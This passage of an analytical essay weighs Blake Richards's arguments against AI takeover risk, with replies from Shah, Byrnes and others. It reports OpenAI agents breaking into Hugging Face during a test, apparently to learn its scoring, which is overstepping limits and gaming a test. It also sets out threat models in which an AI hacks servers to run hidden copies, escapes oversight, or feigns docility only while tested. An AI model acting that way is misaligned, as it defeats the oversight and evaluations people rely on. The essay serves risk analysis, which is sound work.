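Shah agreed that reinforcement learning mostly couldn't handle delays like these when an agent starts from nothing, but he doubted that powerful AI needs to learn this way. People or other AI systems can say which actions along the way were useful, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Developers can also reward good reasoning instead of good outcomes, or train a model to predict something hard, such as human writing, until it learns whatever people do when they plan. Shah pointed out that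 people don't learn long-term planning by trial and error either.

As Trazzi reminded Shah, Richards hadn't offered any of this as an argument about risk, so it would be unfair to count progress here against his views on risk.

AI agents have become much better at long tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. Such agents are first pretrained on human text, so their success supports Shah's view that they can get much of their planning ability from it. Their success doesn't show that they can work out which of their actions caused a result that came a month later.

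### A better programmer

Richards objected that the usual story of recursive self-improvement depends on each new version being "just smarter across the board". He expected an AI that is really good at programming to produce an AI that is better at programming but might be no better at protein folding or causal reasoning. He accepted that AI could help people keep getting better at building AI, but he didn't expect a "runaway train".

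He also said that the programmer might write other AIs that are good at other things. This concession weakens his argument, because if each new programmer is better at building AIs, the protein folders and negotiators it builds can improve too, even if the programmer never learns to do anything else.

Shah mostly accepted that a better coding AI might be better only at coding, but thought the case for explosive growth still held. He argued that more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more "people" (here, AI researchers), who come up with more ideas. These researchers don't all have to be good at everything.

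Whether such a loop runs away depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI research doubles its output in 12 months, and each further doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into five years. In practice, something such as a shortage of chips would stop them first. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, research keeps improving but never runs away. The steady improvement Richards expects is therefore possible, but the case for it needs an argument about diminishing returns, not the one he gave about specialisation.

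Specialisation could still slow progress by leaving bottlenecks. If agents did half the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only twice as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The Rundown AI reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

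The unevenness fits Richards's picture rather well. But OpenAI's agents are helping to build general models, and GPT-6.2 is better than its predecessors at much more than programming. An AI that is better at programming can therefore help build a system that is better at many things, as long as the developers want one.

It is harder to say how much faster research is going. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since January 2025, but The Rundown AI notes that they also had more computing power. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading that ratio as a threefold speed-up, because it measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Outsiders can't easily check how much research has sped up. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic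 in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Shah's other reply was that the danger doesn't depend much on this loop. If AI becomes far more capable than humanity, people have a problem whether it took two years of AI improving AI or thirty years of human effort. The slower route would leave more time to prepare, so the loop affects how urgent the problem is. But even if Richards were right about runaway growth, he would still need a separate reason to think AI will stay manageable.

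### Weird silly behaviors

Richards said he would change his mind if scaling alone got rid of weird behavior, with no change in architecture or in how people feed in data. At first he ruled out only "radically" changing these, but he then withdrew the word. He said existing systems were impressive, but that it didn't take much probing to find "weird silly behaviors", which might disappear with "another couple orders of magnitude" of scaling.

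Mistakes on questions that are easy for people have become rarer but have not disappeared. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and kept only those that reviewers agreed would be absurd to get wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

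However, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, if its errors are independent. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the top five models averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses.

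Kelly and colleagues searched for failures, so their figures don't measure how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. But Richards had asked whether people could still find silly mistakes if they tried hard, and they clearly can.

It is less clear why this should reassure anyone. One reader of Trazzi's post replied that an AI could speed up research, or even take over the world, while still making occasional silly mistakes, which would look strange to us just as ours might look strange to it. Another reader suggested collecting human mistakes that would seem equally laughable if an AI had made them. A model that has trouble with coffee mugs evidently need not be weak at everything else. Kelly and colleagues themselves point out that AI has reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and has helped make formally verified progress on the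 Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Richards's test is also hard to apply, because nobody has scaled models up while keeping everything else the same. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a model trained with 10²⁶ has used roughly 300 times as many, which is more than a couple of orders of magnitude. But developers have also changed the data, added long stages of reinforcement learning and taught models to reason before answering. If the silly mistakes vanished, Richards could fairly say that scale alone hadn't removed them, and people worried about AI could fairly reply that their concern never depended on scale alone being enough.

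## Takeover, alignment and misuse

Richards gave Trazzi a separate reason to expect that people would stay in control. To take over, an AI would have to know how to get around people's power over it, and he thought someone would have to "create an AI that specializes in that". The alternative was a master AI that programs other AIs and also knows how to manipulate people, but he didn't expect an AI that is really good at programming to be particularly good at manipulation.

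This argument applies Richards's view that AI systems stay specialised. It has the same weakness as his argument about self-improvement, because a programming AI could write another AI that specialises in manipulation. The programming AI would have to realise that it needed one, but that takes much less knowledge of people than manipulating them does.

### Escape without persuasion

Shah found it very plausible that the first strong coding AIs would be poor manipulators, but he doubted that they would need the skill. A coding AI could hack into servers that people monitor less closely and run copies of itself there. The copies could then learn and plan the next move. The AI would have to understand that people are watching its own server and wouldn't want it to achieve its goals. Shah thought this was nowhere near a human-level understanding of how to manipulate someone.

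In August 2026 METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is roughly the skill Shah had in mind, though a break-in is far from a takeover. Copies of an AI on someone else's servers use electricity and computing power, and the owner can switch the machines off after noticing them. To keep running, an AI would have to stay hidden or find people willing to help it, and persuasion would be useful after all in recruiting them.

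Language models can already persuade people quite well. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In the same year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Giving the models personal facts or making them larger helped little, but training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more effective.

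The second experiment gives Richards some support, since special training for persuasion evidently matters. But the researchers added that training to general language models, which didn't have to give up their other skills to benefit from it. Both experiments measured changes of opinion on public issues, so they don't show how well a model could talk a suspicious engineer out of shutting down a server.

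### Human evils

In 2022 Richards was much more afraid of what people would do with AI, and of systems that absorb and amplify the bad things in a society, than of superintelligence. On Twitter he said he thought superintelligence was unlikely enough this century, and irresponsible use of "dumb AI" likely enough, that he worried much more about the irresponsible use. He also suspected that half the appeal of worrying about superintelligence was that it let people, particularly in tech, avoid hard questions about the present.

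In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes agrees with Richards about misuse, listing weapons, surveillance and growing inequality among the real and serious problems. But he thinks misuse is no reason to dismiss the danger of a takeover. He compares that argument to a lecturer telling an audience not to worry about rising seas because people are dying of heart disease right now. The audience would think the lecturer was nuts, but Byrnes says people nod solemnly at the same argument about AI. He expects the two dangers to go together to some extent, because people have trouble inspecting what a large network has learned, which makes both a harmful recommendation algorithm and an AI with bad aims harder to catch.

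Byrnes admits in a footnote that money and careers are limited, so people have to choose between problems. His example is a 10% chance that out-of-control AI kills 8 billion people within 20 years, which comes to 800 million expected deaths. If the chance were one in a million, the figure would be 8,000, fewer than heart disease kills in a day. Byrnes says the real disagreement is whether the chance is more like 10% or "1-in-a-gazillion", and that nobody can settle this by studying misuse. Richards's tweet did offer a probability, but it was a judgement about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and it looks much less reliable now than it did in 2022.

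Richards's remark that AI will reflect human evils doesn't rule out a takeover. Many people want power and some seize it, so an AI that had learned its ambitions from people might try to do the same. Misuse can also turn into a takeover. Someone might tell a group of AI agents to take control of a company or a country and then find that the agents no longer respond to instructions.

### What a brain-like AI would want

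Byrnes thought Richards's own research gave a reason to worry. Byrnes shares its assumption that the cortex learns by reducing loss functions, and estimates that well over 90% of the human brain's volume is devoted to learning during a person's life. The genome more or less hardwires the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, and he thinks this small part supplies the innate drives.

He then asks what happens if researchers like Richards succeed. Once they understand how the brain learns, others could build an AI that learns as well as a person does and give it any drives they like. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from a reward for winning. With a different reward, it would have become superhuman at suicide chess, where the aim is to lose your pieces. A machine that learns like a brain therefore wouldn't automatically be friendly, lazy or inclined to follow social norms. It would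 need loss functions that lead to those traits.

Byrnes says nobody knows which loss functions would make such an AI try to bring about human flourishing, or even which would produce an AI that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity. Part of the difficulty is that hardwired circuitry has to calculate the loss, and he argues that this circuitry can't refer in any straightforward way to ideas that the rest of the brain learns later. A parent may want their children to have fulfilling lives, but nobody is born with a brainstem that can detect a fulfilling life, so cruder signals must guide learning until that wish forms.

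Byrnes wants neuroscientists to find those signals, starting with the ones behind friendship, envy and the sense of justice. He complains that the researchers who know most about algorithms study how the brain reduces its losses and mostly ignore what the losses are. Richards had worked on the brainstem earlier in his career, so Byrnes encouraged him to take up the problem. A solution would show how to build AI with roughly human moral intuitions. Given what he has seen of humans, Byrnes doesn't find this entirely reassuring, but he thinks it might be a start.

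One commenter replied that Byrnes was focusing on the wrong thing, because a system's architecture matters much more than its loss function. The commenter claimed to be able to design, for any reward function, an agent that earns a huge reward and also destroys the world. Other architectures, the commenter said, would be useful with the right reward function and would never destroy the world with any reward function. The commenter also thought that probably no loss function would keep a system aligned under unlimited pressure to optimise.

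Byrnes accepted that nobody can predict an agent's behavior from its reward function alone, but he had asked which loss functions would work with the brain's kind of architecture. He said it is easy to make an agent harmless by making it weak. If the commenter meant safe architectures for agents powerful enough to count as AGI, that would be a complete solution to AI safety, and Byrnes wanted to see the details. He would say that "maybe", instead of "probably", no loss function works. Almost no human wants to exterminate humanity, and he was skeptical that a much smarter person with the same instincts and upbringing would come to want it, though he said he mainly didn't know.

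The objection makes the problem harder and does not strengthen Richards's position, since it means developers may have to get both the architecture and the loss right. Byrnes's argument is about brain-like AI and applies less directly to language models, which pick up many human attitudes from the text they learn to predict. Richards's picture of AI as a mirror fits that stage of training fairly well. But developers then train these models further with rewards they choose, which raises Byrnes's question again.

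### Why Richards expected cooperation in 2023

By November 2023, when he appeared on the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards expected AI systems to be broadly capable. He could no longer assume that an AI good at programming would be bad at manipulating people, so he needed a reason why an AI that could take over would not try to. He had recently made his case in *The Economist*, next to an article by Bengio about the dangers of AI.

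Richards described his disagreement with people like Bengio as relatively small. He thought it possible, maybe even likely, that misaligned AI systems would do things with very bad consequences in the not too distant future, but he didn't believe that a rogue superintelligence would wipe out or enslave humanity. He said that people who feared this often misunderstood evolution. In his account, species mostly survive by finding a niche that complements the niches of others, and they fight for dominance only when they want the same one. He argued that AI and people don't want the same niche, and that AI depends on people to generate electricity, mine materials and make chips, so an AI with an instinct for survival and reproduction would want to preserve humanity "above all".

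This led him to the opposite conclusion from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer who had once taught him. They feared superintelligence, while he thought a smarter AI would be more likely to cooperate. He was more afraid of something like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which ends the world by following a simple rule.

His definition of intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm doesn't fully support this argument. On that definition, a more intelligent AI will be better at following its norm, whatever that is. It will protect people for the sake of its own survival only if survival is its aim. An AI whose norm is to finish a task might have no reason to protect itself, or the people who supply its electricity, once the task is done. Richards was answering people who worry about AI with survival instincts, and his reply doesn't cover AI without them.

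### Three routes to extinction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an article in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, develops the same idea in more detail. Agüera y Arcas founded the team at Google that Richards later joined. The article responds to a statement of 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, which called for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards and his colleagues grant for the sake of argument that an AI might become better than people at almost any cognitive task, then list three ways in which one species has driven another to extinction.

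| Route | Why it doesn't apply to AI now | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | People supply AI's energy, materials and chips | Full automation of the supply chain |
| Hunting and over-consumption | AI can't physically hunt people | Autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction |
| Altering the climate or habitat | AI's emissions are small beside those of construction and transport | A great expansion of data centres, which people would have to build |

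The first row contains Richards and colleagues' main condition for danger. They write that if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and the logistics between them all ran without people, a superintelligence might decide that humans are superfluous or a drain on resources, and kill them. They expected such automation to take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software, and they saw each major step towards it as a checkpoint where people can intervene. Richards said on the podcast that you can't "back prop your way out" of designing a good robotic limb. Robots have improved since then, but the condition is not met in 2026, because mines, ports and chip factories still need many people.

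They argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, and point to the Late Devonian, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped kill three-quarters of all species. This is a good reply to the claim that smarter species always eliminate less intelligent ones. But the plants weren't hostile to the animals they killed or competing with them, so the example also suggests that AI could destroy people as a side effect of something else.

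They also consider the possibility that an AI might manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They propose working on the manipulation that already happens, with training and software like those that companies use against phishing. This is sensible, but they have dropped, without saying so, Richards's 2022 claim that a capable AI would be a poor manipulator. They even suggest that people using AI to manipulate other people may be the foremost danger. That undercuts his claim, because a general model that can manipulate people skillfully for a scammer has that skill whoever is directing it.

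### Alive but not in charge

Under the cooperation argument, an AI has a reason to keep people only while it needs them. Richards and colleagues more or less accept this, since they name the point at which the need would end. But an AI could foresee that point too. Until then, an AI that likes people and one that is waiting to get rid of them would both benefit from cooperating, so we could not tell from years of good behavior which kind we had. One critic of the article compared the second kind to an employee who pretends to be devoted to the job but only wants the salary.

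Even while AI needs people, that is a reason to keep them alive and working, not to leave them in control. Richards and colleagues write that people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. The comparison is less comforting than they intended, because people look after plants but also decide which ones to grow and where, and clear forests when they want the land. An AI that depended on human labor would have a motive to control it. The critic similarly said that people would have handed the future to overlords who keep them around as a resource. If that were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

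The checkpoints are a better argument, because nobody can automate the world's mines and power stations overnight or unnoticed. But people might not stop at a checkpoint. The critic expected governments to give AI more and more authority over infrastructure to get ahead of their rivals. Richards himself said that armed forces would feel a natural push towards autonomous weapons, and that rivalry between countries would add to it. The same pressure could lead people to continue past the checkpoints he was relying on.

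Other parts of the critic's reply are weaker. The critic assumes an AI that has practically every human ability and would prefer a world without people, and infers that it would find some way to win. But Richards doubts that an AI would have that preference, and the critic admits to having no detailed plan for how the AI would win.

### Wild or domesticated

Richards thought evolution favors cooperation between people and AI, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew the opposite conclusion from the same theory in 2023. He argued that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves, and that AI systems will have all of these. In his view, companies and armies under pressure from competitors will keep whichever systems help them most and let those systems make more decisions. If deception or a drive for power helps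 a system spread, Hendrycks expects those traits to spread with it.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to copy, and they can choose docile ones, as breeders did with dogs. But they agreed with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

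So whether evolution favors cooperation or conquest depends on who does the selecting and what they can see. Domestication seems the better description of AI today. But unlike a dog, a capable AI might know what it is being selected for, so a developer who selects for docile behavior in tests could end up with systems that are docile only in tests.

### Limited attention

Richards and colleagues objected to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, though they didn't want research on it to stop. Governments pass only so many laws, they argued, and people can attend to only so many problems. They compared the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning one should always worry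 about extinction.

This is a fair objection to anyone who uses infinities, but Byrnes doesn't use them in his calculation. If the loss is 8 billion deaths rather than infinite, a small enough probability does make the danger unimportant. Richards and colleagues mention asteroids as another existential risk that people spend little on. But astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth and can work out how likely a collision is, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

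Their stronger example of a real conflict is a ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download, which might help prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control but could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. In other cases the same work serves both purposes. The critic's example was research into how networks work inside, which could help explain why a model spreads falsehoods and reveal what it is aiming for. Richards and colleagues themselves favored research on detecting manipulative behavior that emerges without engineers intending it.

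### Auditors and weapons

On the podcast, Richards proposed that outside auditors should examine AI models before companies release them to the public. Because customers would trust a certified product more, he would start with a voluntary scheme like the one in finance, where companies pay an agency such as Moody's to rate them. He also thought the courts should be able to hold a company responsible for obvious negligence. For products that can badly hurt people, such as self-driving cars, he would consider either compulsory audits or legal liability for companies that skip them. He was wary of going further because he thought strict rules for everything could damage a young industry.

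Moody's is an unfortunate model for AI auditors because, before the 2008 financial crisis, it and other agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that then collapsed, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings. Richards expected some people to object to the idea, and this history is probably the main reason to do so. An auditor paid by the company it audits may also have little say over what it can publish. It is also easier to check whether a model leaks private data than whether it would still behave well if it no longer needed people.

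Richards wanted much stricter rules wherever AI could kill. He said that ideally AI would only supplement human decisions in war and never decide to pull the trigger, and he hoped nobody would be dumb enough to put an autonomous system in a nuclear chain of command. He compared this to medicine, where a company needs a government regulator's approval and can't simply pay for a private audit. Such rules would guard against misuse and accidents, and also keep a rogue AI away from the weapons that his *Noema* article treats as the most direct way for it to kill large numbers of people.

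His host, Jon Krohn, said armies might not go along with it. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can choose its own target has an obvious advantage. Richards agreed and said this was what kept him up at night.
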